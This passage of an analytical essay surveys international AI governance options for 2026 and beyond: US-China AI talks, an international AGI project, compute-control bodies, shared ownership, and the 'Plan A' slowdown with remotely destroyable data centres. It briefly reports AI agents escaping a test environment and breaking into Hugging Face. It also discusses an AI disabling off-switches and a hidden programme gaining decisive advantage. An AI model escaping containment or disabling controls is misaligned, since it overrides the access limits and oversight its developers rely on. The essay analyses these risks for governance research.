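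It revived in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, which is roughly the process that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected. The two governments' statements, which it quotes, nearly match, except that the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China to an "AI Dialogue". Both schedule the next exchange for no later than November.

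The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw its working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. By October, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026), officials were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the leaders' next meeting.

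That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Its main result on AI, which Bessent described on returning, was that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. This goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but does not limit how capable either country's AI may become. Bessent said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, as reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026), describes no specific safety mechanism. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), the leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the phrase the two sides had understood differently in May.

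The leaders disagreed in public about wider rules, as Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The dispute over chip export controls is also unresolved, Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The United States is thus using its hold on the chip supply to stay ahead rather than to bring China into a common limit.

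Specialists disagree less about whether the US and Chinese governments should talk than about how much they should attempt. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want a modest exchange of technical practice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems. It would involve no negotiation and would exclude export controls and open-source policy. They recommend that each side send both senior officials and technical experts. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body. They argue from precedent that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

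One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The agreement has lasted 28 years, but China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. A 20-month interruption would outlast the whole takeoff in Gan's main example.

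Talks among larger groups have gone less far. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. Governments held later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. None of these declarations is binding. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's effects and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither has the power to limit what a country develops.

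At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times. If those countries come to depend on Chinese technology, a deal between the United States and China might also limit what they can do. But the partnerships could also help some of them become capable enough that an agreement would need their consent.

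No official process now under way would slow a race, so most of the danger in Gan's model would remain even if the current talks succeeded completely. The talks are useful because they make a later agreement more likely, by establishing contacts and a channel before anyone needs them. Progress has been slow even with two parties. The next AI dialogue is set for two and a half years after the first, which was held in Geneva. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, according to AsiaOne, tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce await a decision.

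## Forms of international governance for few actors and for many

Researchers, rather than governments, have written most of the detailed plans for limiting AI development. Each plan relies on assumptions about how many actors there will be and how much time they will have. A plan that suits two governments with three years to act might be useless if six governments have only three months.

### A joint project with a short monopoly

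Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a US-led multinational project to build AGI. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which is a higher bar than automating AI research. He modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network.

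The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All nine countries would stop training frontier models outside the project. Any training run above 10²⁷ operations would need the project's approval, along with checks that the new model could not automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be.

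The larger runs are meant to give the project a lead that it can use to slow down. MacAskill thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. If rivals' effective training compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, a threefold advantage is a lead of 5.7 months and a tenfold advantage is a lead of a year. The project could pause for about that long in total before a rival caught up.

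This plan works best with few actors. The project would replace several American companies with one actor, leaving two in total if China were the only serious developer outside it. MacAskill would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Non-members that trained no frontier models would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that did train frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with members.

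If several capable countries accepted a trade ban rather than join the project, the project would have a lead but no monopoly, and every pause would shrink that lead. Countries are more likely to stay out if takeoff is long, because they would have years to build their own chip supply and would have less to lose from a ban.

If takeoff is short, the project would be hard to set up in time. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a 1962 American law created the company that would work with other nations on a satellite system, and the partner countries signed interim agreements in 1964. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which replaced them, opened for signature seven years later. Even the interim agreements took about two years to reach, longer than the whole takeoff in Gan's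 main example, so the AGI project would have to exist before takeoff began. MacAskill also proposes an interim treaty, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. This majority is meant to make the plan acceptable to the US government. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other founders would hold 15% of the shares, and another 10% would go to countries in good standing. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

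That last rule could weaken the check on American power. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. Only the founders' separate approval, which any four of the nine could withhold, would then constrain it. The proposal's draft treaty omits this condition.

The founding members would also have physical checks on the project. All of them would have access to kill switches in its data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each would hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it without the consent of two-thirds of them. These checks matter most in a short takeoff with no close rival, when no country outside the project could restrain the United States.

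MacAskill tentatively considers the plan the best feasible option. He worries that bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions, and that secrets are harder to keep when more countries are involved. The larger training runs would also bring AGI closer, which he would accept in return for more control over its development. But if the members then failed to use their lead to slow down, they would have sped up AI without any benefit.

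### A one-month convention

MacAskill has also proposed a convention, which would need much less institutional structure. As Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarizes it, the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and would convene other nations to draft treaties. A panel of experts, guided by benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed the thresholds. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The agenda would include limits on further AI development, new weapons, the ownership of resources in space, and the rights of digital minds.

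The threshold has to come before any country is too powerful to bargain with, but late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously. MacAskill expects a takeoff of months or a few years and an American lead of more than a month. He concedes that a takeoff of days or weeks might be far advanced by the time the delegates met, unless the United States had promised to stop as soon as the panel signaled. In a very slow takeoff, ordinary diplomacy could serve the same purpose, but the convention would do little harm.

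Leading American companies may be only weeks apart, but the US government could make them all pause at once, so the relevant lead is over foreign rivals. If a Chinese company seven months behind kept working, a one-month American pause would cut its lag to six months. The American advantage would fall from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 2 if capability doubled every six months, and from 128 to 64 if it doubled every month. The leader would therefore give up much less of its advantage by pausing at an early threshold, when capability is doubling more slowly.

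Past negotiations suggest that a month is enough to finish a treaty but not to write one from scratch. Delegates from 50 nations agreed on the United Nations Charter in San Francisco between April 25 and June 26, 1945, according to the National WWII Museum's *The 1945 San Francisco Conference and the Creation of the United Nations*. They took two months even though they worked from earlier drafts. Forethought's *Research note on the UN Charter* adds that most of the work happened before the conference, and that the United States and Britain did most of it. The last round of the 1963 test ban talks was quicker, but it followed years of argument and covered one subject, while MacAskill's convention would cover about ten.

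Implementing the treaties could be a bigger problem than drafting them. Suppose that inspectors need six months from the start of the convention to install monitoring equipment. If takeoff would otherwise last 18 months, they finish 13 months before the leader has superhuman AI. If it would otherwise last three months, the leader has superhuman AI in month 4, before the inspections begin. In a short takeoff, the delegates could therefore help most by extending the pause, which MacAskill allows for.

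The month becomes harder to use as the number of actors grows, because each has to check that all the others have stopped. Also, if the panel announced an intelligence explosion and nothing dramatic followed, governments might refuse to pause the next time.

### Joint control of compute

If many organizations could build dangerous AI, governments could control the chips they all need. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a consortium with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member governments would make cloud companies block any training run outside the consortium that exceeded a compute cap, and would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join. Any country could join, and all members would share the benefits. The paper cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30,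 could gather enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. The plan could therefore handle dozens of developers, provided they all needed large numbers of traceable chips.

That condition weakens with time. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a cap of 10²⁴ operations and expected to lower it as algorithms improved. MacAskill's cap, proposed little more than two years later, is a thousand times higher. It is meant to leave existing products alone, so it has to rise with the frontier. If the cap were instead lowered over time to keep blocking a fixed capability, the consortium would have to police more and more ordinary computing.

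A later proposal adds a way for states to stop the monopoly itself. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute into a few monitored sites, far from cities. It would develop safe AI there and let member states run that AI for approved purposes. A country that broke the rules would lose access to the best models, and in serious cases to compute. Independently of the organization, a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off data centres remotely, and as a last resort a single state could attack them.

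The 30% rule makes sense only for a fairly large group. With ten equal members, three votes would be enough to halt a project. If each member independently had a 60% chance of recognizing a real danger, the chance that at least three would recognize it is 99%, but the chance that at least six would is only 63%. A low threshold also makes mistaken halts more likely. If each member independently had a 10% chance of demanding a halt for a bad reason, the chance of an unnecessary halt would be 7%, compared with 65% if one vote were enough. With two or three equal members, however, each has more than 30% of the votes and can halt a project alone. The rule would then be a mutual veto, which two rivals might accept but could easily abuse.

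The organization would also take time to build. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel of six countries under a common authority. France proposed the community in May 1950, the six countries signed a treaty in April 1951, and its institutions began work in the summer of 1952. A two-year process would be too slow for an 18-month takeoff unless governments started early, and fitting the world's AI chips with off-switches could take longer than appointing officials. If the takeoff came first, the chips would still be in national data centres, and the leader would have little reason to hand over its own.

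If the organization succeeded, it would hold most of the world's frontier compute and could become a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The states' off-switches are supposed to prevent that, but they would fail if the organization's AI learned to disable them.

Governments could begin with lighter arrangements. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* suggests a G7-backed consortium that would first gather information about compute and then write standards for its use. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor and harmonize national rules, as well as a US-led project with allies. The consortium or the agency could start with a few members and admit more as new actors appeared. But standards and information do not stop a developer that ignores them, so governments would need stronger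 powers ready before a takeoff began.

### Shares in AI companies

Countries might feel less need to build their own AI if they owned part of someone else's. Bostrom has proposed such a model, which he calls open global investment. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them or force foreign shareholders out.

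The model suits a world with little time mainly because it uses existing company law and needs no treaty. It would also spread gains slightly more widely than a national project. Bostrom compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. An American project that benefited all Americans equally, and nobody else, would score 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. He puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and people in poor countries would own very little under either.

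Shared ownership could also weaken the incentive to race. If the owners of each of two racing companies held 80% of their own company and 20% of the other, they would get 80% of the prize if they won and 20% if they lost. Winning would then be worth only 60% as much to them as before. In Gan's formula, the threshold at which two racing labs stop slowing down would fall from 0.050 to 0.031. If each group of owners held half of both companies, their interests would be identical and the threshold would be 0.0025, the same as under a common rule.

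That calculation applies to companies competing for money. Dividends would not reassure a government that feared an attack. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest is not currently enough to make America's rivals abandon their own AI projects. The chance to invest might make those projects smaller or less urgent, but if it did neither, the number of developers would stay the same.

The promise to respect foreign shareholders would be most at risk in a short takeoff. A company close to superintelligence would be a tempting target for its own government, and a lawsuit could take longer than the takeoff. As protection, Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough countries in a chosen group keep sending signed approvals. A longer takeoff would give foreigners more time to buy shares, but it would also give the host government more time to change the rules. For example, the government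 might ban exports of the best AI on security grounds, so that foreign shareholders received profits but could not use the technology.

### A new competitor from the middle powers

Most of these plans try to reduce the number of independent developers or at least avoid adding any. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-hosted memo with 29 authors, instead proposes adding a joint frontier project by "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure but too little to keep up alone. Currently, these countries can either rely on American or Chinese AI, whose owners could cut off access or copy sensitive data, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

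By the memo's figures, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI chips equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100s in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027 and has committed more than €20 billion. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford.

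But those prices cover only one run and one cluster. Staying at the frontier also requires research computing, which would cost $66 billion for a $6.6 billion run at OpenAI's 2024 ratio of about ten to one. Abecassis and colleagues respond that the project need not match American spending, because DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got fairly close to the frontier for less. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to American companies, so the project would have to persuade many of them to leave.

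The political argument holds even if the project is slightly behind the frontier. The project would still guarantee its members access to advanced AI and make it harder for two countries to set the rules for everyone else. Because its members would have different interests, they would also find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from the rest of the world.

The memo does not weigh these benefits against the danger of a faster race. That danger depends on how many actors are already racing. In Gan's main results, a third lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and a fifth does not raise it further. If the United States and China had each merged their companies into one national project, the bridge powers would be the third competitor, the most dangerous one to add. If five companies were already racing at full speed, a sixth competitor would hardly change the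 pace, although it could still cause a catastrophe itself.

The project would probably also be behind the leaders. Under Gan's formula, a lab a year behind two equal rivals has a 17% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. The leaders would therefore have less reason to hurry than if an equally advanced competitor had joined.

As a rough comparison, suppose that domination by one of the two leaders would be as bad as a catastrophe, and that the project would prevent such domination entirely. If the project cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 47% to 25%, it would be worth building only if, without it, a race that avoided catastrophe had at least a 47% chance of ending in domination. If it cut the chance only to 42%, an 11% chance of domination would be enough. The project would also add another party to any treaty. If each actor had a 63% chance of accepting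 a text, the chance of agreement would fall from 40% with two actors to 25% with three.

The bridge powers could reduce the harm from racing by promising in advance to accept any limit that the United States and China both accepted. They might also get much of the influence that a competitor would give them without building one. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought suggests that allies could win a share of control over an American project by threatening to withhold supplies or to build an "Airbus for AGI". If the threat worked, the number of actors would not rise. For the threat to be credible, though, the allies would need some data centres and researchers of their own, and most of their AI chips would still come from American companies.

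The project needs a long takeoff, or at least a late one. If transformative AI arrived in 2027 and the takeoff lasted six months, the bridge powers would probably have data centres under construction but no frontier model. If the takeoff lasted three years, they could be a year behind and still count as an actor.

### The designs in four cases

In the table, "few" means two or three actors and "many" means five or more. A short takeoff lasts less than six months, and a long one lasts more than two years. The entries are judgements about what each design could achieve.

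| Design | Few actors, short takeoff | Few actors, long takeoff | Many actors, short takeoff | Many actors, long takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AGI project | Strong, if it already exists | Useful while its lead lasts | A lead but no monopoly | Weak unless most actors join |
| One-month convention | Useful if treaties are ready to sign | Useful, and can meet again | Too short to check that all have paused | Useful as a first step |
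| Joint compute authority | Too slow to set up | Possible, with a veto for each side | Too slow to set up | Strong while chips are traceable |
| Open global investment | Quick to start, but property rights may fail | Could soften a commercial race | Quick to start, with little effect on speed | Spreads gains but does not stop a race |
| Middle-power project | Probably too late | A real counterweight, at the highest racing cost | Probably too late | Little extra racing, but little extra balance |

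None of the designs works well when there are many actors and takeoff is short. That combination should be rare if followers arrive at random. With one new follower every six months on average, a six-month takeoff has about a 2% chance of including five or more actors. But the leading American companies are much closer together than that, so the real chance is higher unless their government merges them or controls them jointly.

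Governments do not know which case they will face, so measures that help in all four are the safest to start with. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the tasks of international bodies into two groups. The first is research and the spread of technology, and the second is making and enforcing rules. Building a shared understanding of the risks belongs to the first group, and governments can begin it before they agree on any limit.

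The convention needs an agreed capability test to trigger its pause, the AGI project needs one to tell whether an outside model could automate AI research, and a compute authority needs one to know when to lower its cap. The tests have to be frequent and cover models that companies have not released. If testers visit every 12 weeks, a dangerous capability goes unnoticed for six weeks on average, which is twice as long as a three-week takeoff.

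Quick incident reports can keep either of two actors from mistaking an accident for an attack, and when there are many actors, they can warn the others about a fault that their own systems may share. The channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could help prevent such a mistake between them, but other countries would have to join for it to warn them about shared faults. Reports are also useful in a long takeoff because they build up evidence about which safeguards fail.

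Several draft treaties already exist. MacAskill's proposal includes one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out another, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains its own provisions. Further drafts could draw on the prohibition on superintelligence that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose, or on AI 2040: Plan A, a scheme described by Semafor for a temporary US-Chinese pause. Diplomats could settle definitions and inspection methods now and leave the size of the compute cap blank until they know what AI can do.

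A treaty of this kind should not depend on a fixed number of members. It could take effect once the countries with most of the world's AI compute had signed, and let others join later on the same terms. To work in a short takeoff, it would also need a clause applying the limits from signature, since ratification can take years.

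## What happens to the number of actors when governance slows development

A treaty that limits AI development would itself slow development. People who defend premise 1 usually have technical causes in mind, such as hard research problems or scarce chips. When governments or companies choose to slow down, the number of actors depends on whom the slowdown binds and what it limits. One leader could slow down alone, everyone could slow down under a common rule, or everyone could stop.

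### When one actor holds back

Suppose that the leader reaches transformative AI in month 0, its followers reach it in months 4, 9 and 20, and each needs another 12 months to build superhuman AI. If the leader pauses for six months, it finishes in month 18, but the first follower finishes in month 16. The pause therefore delays the first superhuman AI by four months, and a different company builds it. Three actors have reached transformative AI by then, the same number as without the pause.

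In general, a leader that pauses alone delays the first superhuman AI by the length of its pause or by its nearest follower's lag, whichever is shorter. The pause mainly changes who leads. In this example, it would add an actor only if some company were between 12 and 16 months behind.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues, makes similar estimates for countries. If the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

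The delay would be longer if followers depended on the leader's discoveries. A company that only copies would reach the paused leader's level in month 4 and then have nothing new to copy. Kokotajlo expects an American slowdown to slow China for this reason. But Chinese companies have made advances of their own, so they would probably not stop altogether.

In an August 2026 interview for Lawfare, Kokotajlo sorted the American government's options by speed. Plan D is to race. Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China, which he estimated was about six months behind. Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, with measures ranging from strict export controls to cyber sabotage and strikes on data centres. Because Plan B puts foreign developers further behind as well as slowing the American takeoff, fewer actors might reach transformative AI than under Plan C, but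 the risk of war would be higher.

Two companies have recently held back unilaterally. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI did not visibly lose its position because of the pause, since its GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and held the record on Epoch AI's index until November. But OpenAI had probably done most of the work on that model before the pause.

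In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks. Its best model had come out eight days before OpenAI's. If OpenAI keeps up its pace, the delay could put Anthropic about five weeks behind.

### When everyone holds back

A rule that applies to all developers can limit the speed of research or the level of capability. If it slowed everyone's research equally, the takeoff and most lags between developers would lengthen in proportion, so the rule would add few actors. Rodriguez and Cox list one such rule among the measures that Kokotajlo favours. It might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. A leader with ten times a follower's chips would still have ten times the follower's research compute.

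A ceiling on capability has a much larger effect, because it stops the leader while its followers keep advancing. If a ceiling at the transformative level lasts two years, the followers that are 4, 9 and 20 months behind all reach it, so four actors have the same capability when the ceiling is lifted.

Governments could also raise the ceiling gradually. Suppose that it rises by 7 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the leader stays at the ceiling, and a follower starts 8 points below it. The follower closes the gap in about 14 months if it can gain 14 points a year, but never catches up if it can gain only 5. Any developer that can improve faster than the ceiling rises will eventually reach it, so more developers will reach a ceiling that rises more slowly.

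If everyone stops below the transformative level, no actor reaches it for as long as the rule holds. The leader's advantage in knowledge would probably still shrink, because over ten years researchers would change jobs and secrets would leak, even if nobody trained a new model. An advantage in chips could last longer, especially if companies could still buy them.

### If the limit fails

Chips that accumulate during a slowdown would make a later race faster. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, cites a higher estimate from the AI Futures Project of about five times. If total compute grows by a factor *C*, and each tenfold increase speeds up research by a factor *s*, the takeoff becomes shorter by a factor of

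*s*^(log₁₀ *C*).

The table applies this to a takeoff that would have lasted a year without the extra chips.

| Growth in compute during the slowdown | Takeoff if tenfold compute gives 3 times the speed | Takeoff if it gives 5 times the speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10-fold | 4 months | 2.4 months |
| 100-fold | 41 days | 15 days |
| 10,000-fold | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

A six-month pause by one company adds little to this danger, because little compute accumulates in six months. A full stop that also halts chip production adds almost nothing to it. The most dangerous case is a ceiling that lasts for years while companies keep buying chips.

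Suppose that an agreement holds ten companies at a transformative-level ceiling while the world's compute grows a hundredfold. If the agreement then fails, all ten count as actors at once. With that much compute, the takeoff would last only 15 to 41 days, so a company that secretly started two weeks early might finish before the others could respond. No governance design handles this combination of many actors and a short takeoff well.

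More chips may not speed up every step, and Ord's minimum generation time suggests a lower bound on how long a takeoff lasts. If three months of a year-long takeoff cannot be shortened and the other nine shrink 25-fold, the takeoff lasts about 3.4 months. That is still fast, but rivals would have some time to notice and react.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a deliberate slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which presents its recommendation as a story. In the story, the United States makes good choices and other countries act in their own interests. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than if everyone had gone at full speed.

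In the Plan A scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the next president makes a deal with China. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that China might accept because its leaders share American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Because the two governments do not trust each other, the deal has to work even if each tries as hard as it can to cheat.

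The United States and China start by telling the few companies that design and make advanced AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check. They also locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. Other countries can join as observers with limited influence, and in return they get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no single world regulator.

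The deal separates two kinds of data centre. Some only run finished models for customers, whose conversations stay private. Slow connections between the chips make these centres very inefficient for training. The others do research and training and publish everything they do. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this openness as the main way the countries would decide what to regulate. Outside scientists could see a risky method while a company was still testing it, and a government could check that a rival was following the rules.

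Companies keep building more capable models in the early 2030s, but only up to a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. Most of the improvement comes from larger training runs, because the two governments restrict new algorithms. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and hold it there while researchers work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

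This is slow only by comparison with an intelligence explosion. According to Rodriguez and Cox, economies in the story grow so fast that governments limit them to one doubling a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work.

### Why its authors want more actors

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he would like more frontier companies in more countries, whereas most governance proposals treat extra developers as a problem. He called having several companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalize them all.

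Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a slowdown with open research and no intelligence explosion "will naturally create a situation where other companies and countries catch up". Followers have far more time if takeoff lasts about ten years instead of one. With one new follower every six months, the random version of the formula gives 21 actors instead of three, although there may not be 21 organizations that can afford to build transformative AI. Open research also saves followers much of the time they now spend working out the leader's methods.

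Followers would still need chips to use the research they read, and the plan gives them chips too. According to Davidson's critique, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal, China 8% and everyone else 12%; by 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. The number of actors therefore depends largely on a political decision about who gets a licence to buy chips. The same slowdown would add far fewer actors if research were secret and the distribution of chips stayed as it was before the deal.

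Gan's model supports part of this reasoning, since labs that publish their research immediately can't gain a head start by racing. With more actors, there are still more who could make a mistake that harms everyone, and the plan relies on public scrutiny and the ceiling to prevent such mistakes.

### Hidden chips and the deadline

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and investigators could trace many of the rest through sales records. Alexander says that equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take one or two years to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would initially cost less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

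A government that planned to cheat could start hiding chips before the deal. A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a project member, quotes its estimate for a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal. The estimate, with 80% confidence, is that the effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation.

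According to Alexander, the project calculates that a hidden programme with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. The leading companies were about to finish the same work in a year. The hidden programme would take longer partly because it would have about 30 times less compute than they had before the deal. If ten times as much compute makes research five times as fast, then 30 times less makes it about 11 times slower, and a year's work takes 11 years.

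If tenfold compute makes research only three times as fast, however, the same work takes about five years, and the hidden programme could finish in the mid-2030s. This estimate leaves out the chance of detection and any published algorithms the programme could use. It still shows that greater dependence on compute reduces one of the plan's dangers while increasing another, since it slows a hidden programme but speeds up the race if the deal collapses.

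The plan treats the deal's collapse as a bigger concern than hidden programmes. It puts the chance that a hidden programme reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal falls apart or badly weakens by then at about 50%. It also considers hidden programmes much more worrying if the deal starts late, when AI is already automating AI research.

These risks are why the plan has a deadline. Alexander gives four reasons not to wait for many decades:

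- **The deal may not last.** The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had been in effect for a little over two years when the United States left it.
- **A hidden programme keeps working.** The open projects have to finish before it does.
- **Dangerous AI gets cheaper to build.** Eventually, so many people could train it that no inspector could find them all.
- **AI could prevent other disasters.** The longer the delay, the longer people live with risks such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war that safe AI might reduce.

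The time left before AI becomes much cheaper depends heavily on the agreement's rules. At the recent pace of progress in chips and algorithms, costs fall a thousandfold in 4.6 years. If the agreement stopped all progress in algorithms, better chips alone would take 17 years to reduce costs that much. The agreement would slow progress in algorithms without stopping it, so the time available is between 4.6 and 17 years.

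The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it. Lawfare's interviewer, Kevin Frazier, cited a figure of 18%, up from 15%, after the Hugging Face break-in. The estimate for Plan D, the race, had fallen from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

### Destroying the new data centres

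The plan would deal with accumulated chips by destroying them if the agreement failed. Data centres built after the deal would have off-switches that both governments could use. American centres might be in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and Chinese ones in Canada. If either side broke the agreement, both would lose their new centres and keep only as much compute as they had at the start. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence by sabotage, except that the rivals arrange the means of sabotage together in advance.

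Kokotajlo describes the arrangement as a fail-safe. If the deal collapsed, frightened governments might fire missiles at one another's data centres anyway, and he thinks off-switches would make a wider war less likely.

Davidson doubts that the plan would work. By his reading, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a year-long takeoff could shrink to two weeks and then to less than a day. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the cheater might already have completed its takeoff or copied its new model elsewhere. It might also have disabled the off-switches and sent troops to guard its data centres.

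Davidson worries most that leaders would refuse to act. Nuclear deterrence relies on neither side wanting to fire first, but this kind of deterrence relies on leaders being willing to do so. A Chinese government that destroyed American data centres in response to cheating would lose its own in return. Both countries would then be back to their old chips, leaving China with a tenth as much compute as the United States, down from a little over half. China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots on which most of the economy would depend by then, since the United States could otherwise quickly build more data centres.

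The plan encourages new actors, but a third would make its main safeguard even harder to make work. If Europe caught up, it might have to build some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest, but China and Europe could break the deal together.

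Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the centres automatically. That would remove the political hesitation, but a false alarm could then wipe out much of the world economy.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would be without the plan. If an ordinary race were 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could not be much worse. If the risk were 10% because a shortage of compute prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could make such an explosion possible and leave the world much worse off.

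### Other objections to the plan

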